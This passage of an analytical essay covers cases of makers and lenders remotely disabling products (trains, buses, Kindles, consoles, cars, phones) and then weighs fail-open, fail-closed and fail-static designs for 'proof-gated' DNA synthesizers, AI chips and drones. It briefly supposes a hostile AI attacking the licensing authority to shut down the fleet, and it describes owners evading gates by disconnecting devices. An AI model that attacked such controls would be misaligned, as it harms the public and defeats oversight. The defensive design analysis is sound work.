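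Much of the copyright claim depends on a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program (reconstruct readable code from it) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that SPS and Dragon Sector corrected no error, because they changed only a stored value. It also argues that neither they nor the operator lawfully held the software. If the second argument succeeds, an operator that owns a train could have no right to decompile its software to find out why it won't start.

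The case's status in 2026 is unclear. Newag's accounts for 2025, signed on 24 April 2026, report neither a win nor a loss against Dragon Sector, and their note on court cases discusses only old land disputes (Newag, 2026). According to Newag, Poland's competition office declined to open a case against the company in 2022 because it considered the complaints a matter for the civil courts.

### A bus that its maker could stop

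In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could update its bus's software and run diagnostics over the mobile network, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

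Ruter reported no case in which Yutong had done this. Yutong said it used the buses' data for maintenance and that nobody could see it without the customer's permission. Almost any maker that can update its product remotely has the capability shown in the test, and the test is not evidence that Yutong plans to use it.

The Yutong bus case shows how a buyer can prepare before anything goes wrong. All the bus's connections ran through one SIM card, so Ruter could isolate a bus by removing the card. Ruter also planned to delay incoming updates so it could inspect them first. Both precautions work because the bus, unlike a device with an expiring license, keeps running without a connection.

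### Approved and disputed stops

| Case | Who gave the order | Ground offered | Warning | Legitimate users affected | Way back into service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol, 2022 | The dealer or John Deere | None stated, though the machines were stolen | None | None reported | None reported |
| Newag trains, from 2022 | Nobody admits it | None | None | Operators, passengers and the independent workshop | Newag's technicians or Dragon Sector could unlock most trains |
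| Deye, 2024 | Deye, through an automatic check | Contracts with distributors and missing certification | None reported | Homeowners, some of whom may not have known of any breach | Seek approval or buy a replacement |
| Starlink, 2026 | Ukraine's government, through SpaceX | Cabinet resolution | A few days | Owners who registered late | Register and wait up to 48 hours |

Commentators approved of the Melitopol lock because they disliked the looters, although it had the weakest procedure of the four cases. The public doesn't know who ordered it, under what authority, or whether a second person had to agree. Starlink's registration had a published legal basis, a known decision-maker and a way to restore service, yet it cut off many more people who had done nothing wrong. Approval of one shutdown is therefore poor evidence that whoever ordered it would use the power well against somebody else.

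The Melitopol lock was also unusually easy to target, because the thieves still had the machines. With the inverters, any breach of contract was the seller's, but the homeowner lost electricity. Devices change hands, and an authority that disables one by its serial number always disables it for whoever has it at the time.

None of the holders had a known way to challenge the decision before an independent body while their device still worked. The only lawsuit that followed concerns the trains, and it is against the people who got them running again.

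## Products that lose functions after sale

Companies have removed functions from e-readers, game consoles, cars and phones after customers had paid for them. Their reasons included copyright disputes, running costs, pricing and the risk of fire. Most of these cases became known because complaints reached the press. They show how the power to disable devices can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it is abused, because the press rarely covers correctly targeted shutdowns or wronged customers who give up quietly.

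### Enforcing rights and rules

In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. The publisher selling them through Amazon's store didn't own the rights. Amazon acted after the rights holder complained, and it refunded the buyers, according to a company statement in eWeek's *Amazon Offers Refund for Deleted Copies of Orwell Novels*.

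A high school student who had been making notes in a copy of *1984* wasn't satisfied with the refund and sued, along with another Kindle owner. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the company's solution "stupid" and "thoughtless" in an apology that appears in Retail Customer Experience's *Jeff Bezos apologizes for Kindle/Orwell incident* (2009). Amazon later offered to restore the books with any notes, and agreed to pay $150,000 to settle the lawsuit.

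In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete customers' books again, with four exceptions listed by the privacy blog PogoWasRight: a court or regulator orders the deletion, it protects customers from malicious code, the customer agrees to it, or the customer doesn't pay. This was an early attempt to limit remote disablement to stated purposes. Amazon could still delete *1984* under the first exception, but the rights holder would have to persuade a court or regulator first.

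Nintendo disables console functions to fight piracy. In June 2025, within weeks of launching the Switch 2, it began blocking consoles that had used the MiG Switch, a cartridge that can hold copied games. A blocked console can't play online or reach Nintendo's shop, even after a reset, but it still plays games offline, according to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*.

The block stays with the console when it is resold. Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) describes a buyer who bought a used console from Walmart at a $50 discount and saw the error message during setup. Walmart accepted the return, but TechRadar warned that people who buy blocked consoles on eBay might not be able to return them.

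Buying a used game can also lead to a ban, because a genuine cartridge can look pirated if a previous owner copied it before selling it. Tom's Hardware reported that a video creator lost online access on a month-old, $450 console after buying an old game on eBay. Nintendo has lifted such bans, but owners had to send evidence of their innocence, and their consoles stayed blocked in the meantime.

On 5 September 2026, Nintendo Switch 2 owners around the world began seeing the same error code, although they said they had used only legitimate games. Nintendo's help page gives the code only one meaning, a permanent ban for breaking the user agreements, so owners who looked it up would have found an accusation and no mention of a fault. The News International's *Nintendo Switch 2 bans lifted after mass 'false ban' incident* (2026) reported that Nintendo appeared to have reversed the bans about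 two days later, by the morning of 7 September in Asia. Customer support blamed a server error, according to Notebookcheck.

Nintendo's system returned a wrong answer instead of failing to respond, so a long license would not have helped, just as it would not have helped against CrowdStrike's faulty update. The damage was small because Nintendo's bans don't affect offline play.

### Cost and price

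The Revolv was a $300 hub for controlling lights, music players and other household equipment. It came with a "lifetime subscription" to an online service it needed to work. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought the maker in late 2014 and announced in February 2016 that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May. The founders' letter to customers, which The Next Web reprinted, said they were putting all their effort into another Nest product and had no resources left for Revolv.

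Nest gave 75 days' notice of the Revolv shutdown through the app and the website, and offered to discuss compensation case by case, according to its statement in Fortune (2016). The decision attracted little attention until 4 April, when a Revolv owner, Arlo Gilbert, criticized it harshly online. Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering full refunds. Perzanowski, in *FTC's Revolv investigation*, suspected that an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contributed heavily to the change. The FTC closed the inquiry in July with a letter by Engle (2016), which gives 19 June as the actual shutdown date.

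Revolv's hubs stopped working because the service's new owner no longer wanted to pay for it, although nobody had accused the customers of anything. A proof-gated fleet would face the same risk, since its authority has to pay for staff, servers and key storage for as long as the devices last. A synthesizer may well last longer than the budget or company its buyer was counting on.

Tesla's reason for removing functions from a used car is less certain. It sold a 2017 Model S to a dealer on 15 November 2019 with two driver assistance packages, Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Three days later, Tesla checked the car remotely and decided it shouldn't have them. A customer bought the car from the dealer on 20 December, with both features advertised, and a software update removed them in January. This timeline comes from Electrek's *Tesla takes away Autopilot from used Model S sold through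 dealer* (2020).

Jalopnik's *Tesla Remotely Removes Autopilot Features From Customer's Used Tesla Without Any Notice* (2020) first reported the removal and accused Tesla of trying to charge for the same features at every resale. The article conceded that removing them before the auction and telling everyone would have been "a bit more defensible". The dealer told Jalopnik that the self-driving software had worked well on several drives.

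The Next Web's *Tesla finally returns Autopilot to second-hand Model S owner* (2020) confirmed that Tesla restored the features within about a week of the report. Tesla blamed a "miscommunication". An error in Tesla's records would fit the timeline as well as Jalopnik's theory. Either way, Tesla checked the car against its own records after selling it, and the dealer and the customer learned the result only when the features disappeared.

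### A phone that could catch fire

After dozens of Galaxy Note 7 phones caught fire, Samsung and the phone companies asked owners in September 2016 to return their Note 7s. By early December, Samsung had collected 93% of those in the United States, according to Fortune (2017). It then prepared an update that would stop the remaining phones from charging or connecting to a mobile network.

Verizon, the largest US wireless carrier, at first refused to distribute the update. In a statement in Fortune (2016), it cited the "added risk" to people with no other phone, who might need to call family or a doctor in an emergency. Verizon changed its mind six days later (Pressman, 2016, *Verizon Now Also Decides To Kill Remaining Note 7 Phones*), but delayed the update until 5 January 2017, more than two weeks after Samsung's release date, so that customers could reach help during the holidays.

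Some owners avoided the update, so Verizon planned to redirect all outgoing calls from their phones, except those to 911, to its customer service. It also warned that it might bill these owners for the full price of the phone, because they had already received refunds.

Verizon had to weigh two dangers to life, that a working phone could burn down a house and that a dead one could leave somebody unable to call an ambulance. Samsung and Verizon had already recovered most of the phones by asking customers to return them, so far fewer people were exposed to either risk. Blocking ordinary calls but keeping 911 then pressed the remaining owners to return their phones without removing the function they might urgently need. The phones could still catch fire, though, so this reduced mode was suitable only for a small remainder.

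### Cars that lenders can switch off

A starter-interrupt device is a small box behind the dashboard that lets a lender prevent a borrower's car from starting. In the version an Austin dealership used in 2010, an employee entered a command on a website, and a pager network relayed it to the box, which blocked the ignition or sounded the horn. The horn helped repossession agents find a car they thought the owner was hiding. The box could not stop a car that was already running, according to PogoWasRight's account of Wired's reporting.

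The industry argues that the devices help people with poor credit. Auto Dealer Today's *Better Than Repossession* (2015) reports lenders' claims that the devices let them finance more customers and that fewer of those customers fall behind. It adds that switching off a car avoids a repossession that might turn violent. The article criticizes newspapers for treating one driver's allegation of a shutdown in traffic as fact. It gives no figures for the benefits, and suggests that legislators investigate them before banning the devices.

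In February 2010, Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account. Police said he then used a former colleague's password to enter the system that controlled remote-disabling devices in customers' cars. He first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 people with the device and worked through it alphabetically, according to the Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*.

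More than 100 drivers found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop honking. Some were stranded at home or at work, paid for tow trucks and lost wages. Others disconnected their batteries to silence the horns. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that the dealership first suspected mechanical faults. It had already noticed odd changes in its records, including a car registered to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Police eventually traced the activity to the former employee's computer and charged him with a felony. Because the commands came through a valid account, the boxes in the cars processed them like the dealership's own.

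Ordinary errors by lenders have stopped far more cars than the Austin incident did. Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, found that loan companies had activated the devices when borrowers were not behind on their payments (*Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022*). The companies blamed errors in their internal systems. Some cars wouldn't start, while others beeped a late-payment warning every time the driver started them, often for several days. The examiners judged this unfair because it caused substantial harm that borrowers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

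The CFPB later sued USASF Servicing, which collected loan payments for a chain of car dealerships in the Southeast. USASF's written policy was to sound warnings for four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. The court's opinion in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024) records how often the company broke this policy from 2016 onward:

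- It wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times.
- At least 5,200 of those borrowers weren't in default or had promised to pay.
- In another 1,500 cases, the company had explicitly promised the borrower that it would not disable the car.
- It also sent more than 71,000 false warnings.

The company attributed the errors to programming mistakes, systems that failed to communicate and human error. It went bankrupt and never answered the lawsuit, so the court accepted the CFPB's allegations without a trial. However, those allegations include the company's earlier admission of the 7,500 wrongful disablements.

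The opinion doesn't give the number of times USASF disabled a car correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. About 64,000 customers bought a particular loan add-on between 2017 and 2021, and the number of wrongful disablements equals roughly one for every eight or nine of them. The ratio across all borrowers would be lower if many did not buy the add-on, and some people may have lost the use of their cars more than once, but wrongful disablements were still much more than occasional.

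The CFPB proposed $500 for each wrongly disabled car and $100 for each day of false warnings, but the judge wanted better evidence that those amounts were typical. In November 2024, the court awarded $32.6 million in consumer relief and a $10 million penalty for these errors, false charges and wrongful repossessions, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. The company had been bankrupt for more than a year by then.

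### How the mistakes came to light

| Case | Notice before the stop | People wrongly affected | What led to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle, 2009 | None reported | Readers who had bought the books in good faith | Public anger and a lawsuit |
| Switch 2, 2025–26 | None reported | Second-hand buyers, and owners hit by a server error | Evidence from owners; Nintendo fixed the mass error itself |
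| Revolv, 2016 | 75 days | Every owner | Publicity and an FTC inquiry |
| Tesla, 2019–20 | None | A customer who bought from a dealer | Press coverage |
| Galaxy Note 7, 2016–17 | Months of recall notices | Possibly people with no other phone | Verizon's delay and the exception for 911 |
| Austin cars, 2010 | None | More than 100 drivers | A police investigation |
| USASF cars, from 2016 | Warning beeps, many of them false | Borrowers who had paid or promised to pay | A regulator's lawsuit |

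Few of these customers had anyone independent to turn to. Amazon, Nest and Tesla offered a remedy after bad publicity, but publicity works best when the story is striking and the company is famous. A borrower with one disabled car and an obscure lender is unlikely to attract the same attention. The CFPB found the pattern at USASF through its power to demand the company's records. Its *Supervisory Highlights* is also a selected sample, since it reports violations but not how many lenders used the devices properly.

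Control over products after sale was also used for purposes other than those given to customers. People accept software updates because they expect repairs and improvements, but Tesla and Samsung used updates to remove functions. In Austin, someone used a debt-collection tool to act on a grudge. Deye's inverters and Newag's trains each raised the suspicion that the manufacturer was using technical control for commercial ends.

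### What a lender may lawfully disable

American law explicitly gives lenders some of this power. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in some form, covers secured loans, in which the lender can claim specific property if the borrower doesn't pay. After a default, the lender may take the property or "render equipment unusable" where it stands. The lender doesn't have to go to court as long as it avoids a breach of the peace, such as a fight. The borrower can't waive this protection, and CALI's *New Article 9 (Part 3) 9-601 thru 9-706* shows that the contract can't redefine it either.

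Article 9's clause on disabling equipment doesn't expressly cover a family car, because Article 9 excludes consumer goods from its definition of equipment. A lender that disables a family car has to rely on its contract and on the argument that disabling a car is milder than repossessing it. A laboratory's DNA synthesizer or a data center's AI chips would normally count as equipment. If the owner had bought them on credit, the lender could have a clear legal right to disable them after a default, independent of any safety authority.

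Connecticut limits "electronic self-help", its term for using electronic means to exercise these rights. Under the statute, which FindLaw reprints, a lender may do this only if the following conditions hold:

1. The borrower has separately agreed to it. In a business loan, a clause that specifically authorizes it is enough.
2. The lender gives at least 15 days' notice, explains the alleged breach, and names a person whom the borrower can contact.
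3. The lender has no reason to know that the shutdown will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects outsiders.

A borrower can recover damages for a wrongful shutdown, including knock-on losses, even if the contract excludes them. The third condition would matter most for a hospital or a water company, whose customers are not involved in the loan dispute. Fifteen days would also give an innocent borrower time to point out a mistake like USASF's, but would be far too long for an authority trying to stop a dangerous machine.

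Other states have done less. Since 2018, New York has required creditors to send a notice that they may disable the car remotely. *Implications of New York Starter Interrupt Device Law Remain Unclear* (Quinn and Munro, 2018) describes this as the law's only substantive requirement. Colorado limits lenders' ability to disable computer programs when they repossess a vehicle (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 4-9-629*). The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that most states had no specific rule, and that officials in some of them considered starter interrupt devices illegal while others allowed them with safeguards.

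Recent attempts to tighten the rules have mostly ended in the industry's favor. In 2025, car dealers and the device maker PassTime got a new Montana law amended, according to *Team effort protects Montana dealers on bill concerning starter interrupt devices* (2025) by NIADA, which represents independent dealers. NIADA also reported that lobbying had won an exemption for the devices in two Florida bills that year.

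A 2026 Colorado bill would have barred lenders from disabling a borrower's only car over missed payments and extended the notice period before repossession from 20 days to 60, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Motor Vehicle Consumer Protections*. A House committee postponed the bill indefinitely on 26 March at its sponsors' request (the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1261* (2026) records the vote).

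### What buyers can find out beforehand

Buyers could at least plan for the end of a product's support if they knew how long it would last. FTC staff looked for this information on 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids, for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). They spent up to three minutes on each product's page and up to three more on a Google search.

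The product pages gave no support period or end date for 163 of the 184 products, or 88.6%. The Google search found nothing for 124. Using both methods, staff found some answer for 64 products and none for the other 120, about 65%. For two products, one page of the maker's website promised "lifetime" support, but another page gave an end date of 2028 for one and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

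The FTC staff chose most of their products from lists of items that PCMag and Consumer Reports had tested, so the percentages may not hold for the whole market. They excluded cars and personal computers, and didn't open linked manuals or warranties, where some makers may have given support dates. They measured what a shopper in a hurry could learn, and did not estimate how often companies withdraw functions. The staff think saying nothing about support could in some circumstances violate warranty law or be a deceptive or unfair practice.

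## Whether a device should fail open or fail closed

Browser makers have argued for more than a decade about whether to fail open or fail closed, and have found serious faults in both. When someone visits a website, the site presents a certificate, and the browser can check with the issuer whether the certificate is still valid. If the issuer doesn't respond, a browser that fails closed blocks the page, while one that fails open loads it anyway.

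Adam Langley, a Google engineer, gave three reasons for failing open in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Revocation checks often get lost for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi may block them until a guest logs in, so a browser that failed closed might refuse to load the login page. And if every browser failed closed, anyone who knocked out an issuer's server could take down many of the websites that relied on it, which would make these servers attractive targets. The servers were already expensive to run. Let's Encrypt's servers handled about 340 billion checks a month at the start of 2025, according to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026).

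Langley nevertheless called a check that fails open "completely useless". To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection, for example with a fake Wi-Fi network, and can then block the check too. ImperialViolet (2012) had already compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repeated the comparison and conceded that accepting certificates after a failed check doesn't protect users from an attack.

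A check that fails open is still useful against attackers who can't block the device's internet connection. For example, someone who emails a malicious program to a victim may have no control over the victim's connection. If the victim's computer checks the program's signature online, the check will usually get through and can stop the program.

### The owner holds the cable

In a proof-gated fleet, the person the authority most wants to stop will often be the owner, who can unplug the network cable. Suppose the authority condemns a DNA synthesizer because it has learned that the laboratory belongs to a terrorist group. If the synthesizer fails open, a careful group would disconnect it and keep using it, so the rule would work best against groups careless enough to leave it connected, which are the least dangerous.

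If the synthesizer fails closed, its owner gains nothing by disconnecting it. Similarly, a bank vault stays locked during a power cut because a burglar could cause one, and the bank's customers can usually wait a few hours for their money.

The case against failing closed is that anyone who can stop the authority from renewing licenses can stop the whole fleet. An attacker may be able to do this by flooding the authority's servers with traffic until the devices' licenses expire, without stealing a signing key or breaking into any device. Tegmark and Omohundro want their scheme to withstand a hostile AI system, but such a system could attack the authority to make the safety mechanism shut down the fleet.

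Silence is one of the easiest external signals for an attacker to fake. Engineers at Google recommend that a server detect its own problems, because an attacker who fakes an external signal could "force an entire fleet of servers into an outage".

A fire exit with an electric lock normally opens when the power fails, because people trapped inside could die within minutes. Many fire exits stay locked from the outside even then, so the building loses little security. A medical implant could use a similar compromise. If a patient with a heart implant collapses abroad, a doctor who has never treated them may need to change its settings immediately. If the implant accepted only licensed equipment, an outage could prevent the change and the patient could die. The implant could instead accept emergency commands from equipment held against the patient's chest, which would give the doctor access without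 exposing the implant to remote attackers.

### Weapons that must always work and never go off by accident

A nuclear weapon has to go off if its crew receives a valid order to use it, and must not explode in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule," according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Crews of land-based missiles also need a launch code from outside. Without the codes, the weapons can't be used, so the system fails closed.

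President Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until planning for these locks was under way, according to the National Security Archive. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

People have a reason to defeat a lock if they fear it will stop them at the wrong moment. Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Owners of proof-gated devices would have the same reason to defeat the gate if outages kept stopping their machines, and they might support politicians who promised to remove it.

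The Department of Defense sets fixed limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Designers can trade some safety features against performance, but every American warhead has to meet these limits.

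Nuclear weapons engineers use "weak links", parts that a weapon needs in order to detonate and that fail at relatively low levels of heat or shock. In a fire, the weak links fail before the locks that prevent detonation do, so the weapon becomes unusable before anything can set it off. A synthesizer's designers could similarly make its pumps depend on the circuit that checks proofs, so that damage to the circuit also stops the pumps.

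Devices that fail closed will stop working if an enemy destroys the authority. According to Forces News, British nuclear submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell the commander what to do if an attack has devastated the country and killed everyone in authority. A fleet's authority could similarly decide in advance what its devices should do during a very long outage and store the signed instructions on them.

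Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how much disruption failing closed can cause, because a weapon can stay locked on an ordinary day without affecting anyone, whereas a hospital needs its computers every day.

### PCs with expired certificates

In 2026, Microsoft had to decide what would happen to PCs that missed a certificate update. Before Windows loads, a feature called Secure Boot checks the software that starts the PC against two stored lists, one of trusted signatures and one of revoked ones, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Three of the certificates Secure Boot relies on dated from 2011, and Digital Citizen's *Windows Secure Boot certificate updates are still rolling out* gives their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026.

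Most PCs were due to receive replacement Secure Boot certificates automatically. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC without them would still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but it would no longer receive new protections for the startup process, including new revocations. Microsoft called this a "degraded security state" in *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). When a customer asked how long such PCs would keep starting, an employee answered in a Microsoft (2026) online discussion that there was "no specific date when it will stop".

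These PCs fail static, meaning they keep rejecting startup software already identified as bad but cannot block anything identified since their last update. This is sensible because malicious startup software usually harms the owner, who therefore has a good reason to install the update. Stopping every outdated PC would probably do far more damage than letting them run.

A proof-gated fleet can't rely on its owners in the same way. The owner of a synthesizer might keep it on an old specification because that specification has a known flaw. Failing static without an end date would let that owner exploit the flaw for as long as the machine lasted.

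### What a silent device can still check

Checking a proof needs no network, so a proof-gated device that holds the whole specification need not stop checking proofs during an outage. A device that fails static keeps rejecting programs not proved to meet the last specification it received.

This makes failing static much safer for a proof-gated device than for a machine with no other check. A synthesizer that has been out of contact for a week still cannot print anything that last week's specification forbids. It lacks only later news, such as that researchers have found a flaw in the specification or a bug in the proof checker, or that someone has stolen or tampered with the device.

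Failing closed often wouldn't help against tampering. Someone who has opened a device and disabled its proof checker can probably disable its license check too, especially if both run on the same secure hardware. The authority would then have to ask other machines or suppliers to refuse to deal with the device. So tampering, though one of the most alarming reasons to condemn a device, is only a weak reason to halt every device that loses contact.

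The other three reasons are still serious. Publishing a correction to the specification may reveal the flaw to attackers, leaving every device that has missed the correction vulnerable. An AI system that is good at finding proofs might also be good at finding harmful programs that satisfy a flawed specification. An owner who knew a correction was coming could disconnect a device first and use the flaw for as long as the device would run offline.

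Failing static therefore needs a time limit, but too short a limit gives little protection against outages. On 2 June 2019, faulty maintenance software shut down the programs that controlled part of Google's network. The network was designed to fail static, and it ran normally without those programs for several minutes. It then withdrew some of its routes, and services in several regions slowed down or became unreachable. Full service returned more than four hours after the failure began, according to Google Cloud (2019).

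Google promised to make the network run for longer without its control programs. The repair had also taken longer because engineers had to rebuild settings that were lost when the programs shut down. A proof-gated device would need to keep its specification in memory that survives a power cut. Otherwise, it could not fail static after one, when the site would most need it to.

Failing static helps when the authority sends nothing, but not when it sends something harmful, like the policy that crashed Google's permission checker in June 2025. A device could keep its previous specification as a fallback, but its owner might then crash the new one on purpose to bring back an old flaw.

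### A rule for when to halt

A device should halt when the expected harm from devices that should have been stopped exceeds the loss from stopping compliant ones. For a single device, let p be the probability that the authority would have stopped it if it could. Let H be the harm a condemned device would do in a day, and C the loss from stopping a compliant device for a day. The device should halt when

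pH > (1 − p)C

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the rule becomes roughly p > C/H. If running a condemned device would do a million times as much harm as running a compliant one does good, the device should halt once the chance that it is condemned exceeds one in a million.

That probability grows with time. Suppose the authority's last message cleared the device, and each day there is a small chance q that something happens that would make the authority want to stop it. After t days of silence, p is roughly qt, so the device should halt after

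t = C/(qH) days

This quantifies the earlier idea of matching the license length to the danger of stopping a machine or leaving it running. The limit is also lower if there are often reasons to stop the device.

The formula assumes that a device that loses contact with the authority is no more likely to be condemned than any other. This is true when the authority has failed, but not when an owner has cut the device off. Suppose a fleet has a million devices, of which 100 belong to condemned owners who block the authority's messages. On a normal day, 1% of the other devices, or about 10,000, also lose contact for innocent reasons, so about one silent device in 100 is condemned. If the authority fails, all million devices go silent, and only one in 10,000 is condemned.

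A device that goes silent alone is thus about 100 times more suspicious than one that goes silent along with the whole fleet. This strengthens the case for a backup signer, whose staff can find out whether one device or the whole fleet has gone silent. The devices' own time limit can then be fairly short.

### A synthesizer, a hospital chip and a drone

The answers vary greatly between devices. The table assumes that every device has a one in 10,000 chance each day of becoming one that the authority would want to stop. All the figures are illustrative.

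| Device | Daily loss if a compliant one stops (C) | Expected daily harm if a condemned one runs (H) | Halt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesizer | $2,000 | $10 million | 2 days |
| AI chip in a hospital | $50,000 | $1 million | About 500 days |
| Data center with 100,000 AI chips | $5 million | $10 billion | 5 days |

**DNA synthesizer.** Stopping the machine delays some research. The $10 million figure assumes that a condemned synthesizer has a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing an outbreak that costs $100 billion. The expected harm from a silent machine is $1,000 on the first day and grows by $1,000 a day, so after two days it passes the $2,000 loss from stopping the machine. If an outbreak were ten times less likely, the limit would be 20 days.

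**AI chip in a hospital.** The chip helps doctors find strokes on brain scans, and most of the $50,000 is harm to patients whose treatment is delayed. The $1 million is a high estimate of the harm one condemned chip could do, for example by helping with cyberattacks. Even so, the chip should keep running for more than a year. The same kind of chip in a large data center should halt after five days, because thousands of chips working together could train a dangerous AI system.

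When it issues a license, the authority would therefore have to know where each chip is and what it is used for. Data center owners would have a strong incentive to claim to be hospitals.

Halting a drone in flight is different because the loss comes all at once. Suppose a crash would destroy a $5,000 drone and have a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss from a crash is then $15,000, while a forced landing would cost $50 for a late parcel and a trip to collect the drone. A condemned drone that finishes its flight would do $1 million of harm.

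If the drone had permission at takeoff and has 20 minutes left to fly, there is only about a one in 700,000 chance that the authority would want to stop it before it finishes. The expected harm is $1.40, so the drone should finish its flight. But if the drone has lost contact in an area where thieves are jamming signals, and one in 1,000 drones that lose contact there is under unauthorized control, the expected harm rises to $1,000. This is much more than the cost of landing but much less than the cost of crashing, so the drone should land.

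A delivery drone on the ground should refuse to take off without permission, because waiting does little harm. In the air, it also needs somewhere safe to land. If drones came down wherever they lost contact, they could land on a motorway, and a thief with a jammer could force them down at a chosen spot and steal their parcels.

### Doing less instead of stopping

The drone's best option is to land, which falls between running normally and halting. The other devices have similar reduced modes. Google's engineers advise choosing these modes in advance, since an emergency is a bad time to decide which functions matter most. They also recommend setting a minimum level of security that nobody may compromise, then making the rest as reliable as possible. For a proof-gated device, the obvious minimum is the proof check.

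**Reduced capacity.** After a day without contact, the synthesizer could print only sequences that it had printed before. Suppose this preserves half of its value and removes 99% of the danger. On day t, the three choices then have these expected costs:

- Running normally costs $1,000 × t.
- Printing only old sequences costs $1,000 in lost work plus $10 × t in expected harm.
- Halting costs $2,000.

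The machine should run normally for the first day, print only old sequences until day 100, and then halt. This reduced mode lets the laboratory keep half its work for more than three months instead of losing all of it after two days. The result depends heavily on the reduced mode removing 99% of the danger. If it removed only half, it would never be the best choice, and the machine should run normally until day two and then halt.

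What the hospital chip can connect to matters more than its capacity. O'Gara and colleagues list the amount of data passing between chips as something a license could measure, because training a model across many chips requires moving a lot of data between them. A silent chip could block most of this traffic and keep reading scans. The restriction would barely affect the hospital if its program fits on one chip, but would make the chip much less useful to someone pretending to run a hospital.

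A synthesizer that stops in the middle of a strand wastes the materials, so it might be allowed to finish any job it has started. The same rule would be dangerous in an AI data center, where training a model can take months, because an owner who expected trouble could start a very long job just before disconnecting. The permission to finish should therefore expire after a fixed time, perhaps a few hours, that is long enough to save the work.

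**A device could bar only new high-risk work.** Amazon's servers kept running existing programs after their leases timed out, and Google's cloud has behaved similarly. In Google's 2019 outage, Cloud Endpoints customers could keep running their existing services with the existing settings. Requests to services created during the outage failed unless the customer had turned on an option to fail open. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that the June 2025 outage did not directly affect infrastructure that customers were already using.

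BTW Media also points out that a system in this state becomes fragile when it needs to replace something. If the hospital's chip breaks during an outage, the spare may count as new and not start. The rule should let a spare run the program that the broken chip was running. It could also let a synthesizer start new low-risk jobs, such as making very short strands, and block only the dangerous kinds.

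A specification could include these limits from the start, so that every program came with a proof for both normal and reduced operation. A drone's program, for example, would need a proof that the drone could land safely from any point on its route. That is harder than proving that the drone stays below a certain height, but an engineer can do it before takeoff, without guessing how long an outage will last.

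### When the harm is catastrophic and nobody knows the odds

The synthesizer's two-day limit depends on a guess that a condemned machine has a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing an outbreak. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the machine should halt after about five hours. If it is one in 10 million, the machine can run for five and a half years. Because the answer varies so much with the guess, the rule gives an engineer little help in choosing a limit.

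Someone who thinks these two chances are equally likely should use their average, about one in 2,000, which gives a limit of about ten hours. Averaging favors halting because the pessimistic estimate almost entirely determines the result, even though it is no more likely to be right than the other.

The problem is worse if the possible harm is human extinction. Tegmark and Omohundro put world output at $105 trillion a year. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $10 quadrillion, about a century of that output. If a silent synthesizer had a one in a trillion chance each day of causing extinction, the expected harm would be $10,000 a day, five times the loss from stopping the machine. Nobody could show that the chance was smaller than that, so the rule would halt every synthesizer as soon as it went silent.

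But the same calculation would also stop a synthesizer that was in contact with the authority, because a licensed machine might carry a one in a trillion risk too. It is an argument against having synthesizers at all. A decision about outages should count only the extra risk from losing contact. An authority that normally accepts a one-day revocation delay can hardly call the second day of an outage intolerable, although it could reasonably call the hundredth day intolerable.

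Another approach is to set a fixed limit on the probability of disaster, as the Department of Defense does. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 synthesizers, and the authority wants no more than a one in a million chance that an outage leads to an outbreak. Under the original guesses, the authority would want to stop one more machine each day, and each of those machines has a one in 10,000 chance a day of causing an outbreak. The total chance t days into an outage is about t²/20,000, which reaches one in a million after three and a half hours. A fleet a hundred times smaller could run ten times as long before reaching the same limit.

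A fixed limit avoids putting a price on human lives, but it still requires an estimate of the odds. Weapons engineers can burn and drop components to see how they fail, but no similar test can show how often a terrorist will exploit a flaw that researchers haven't yet discovered.

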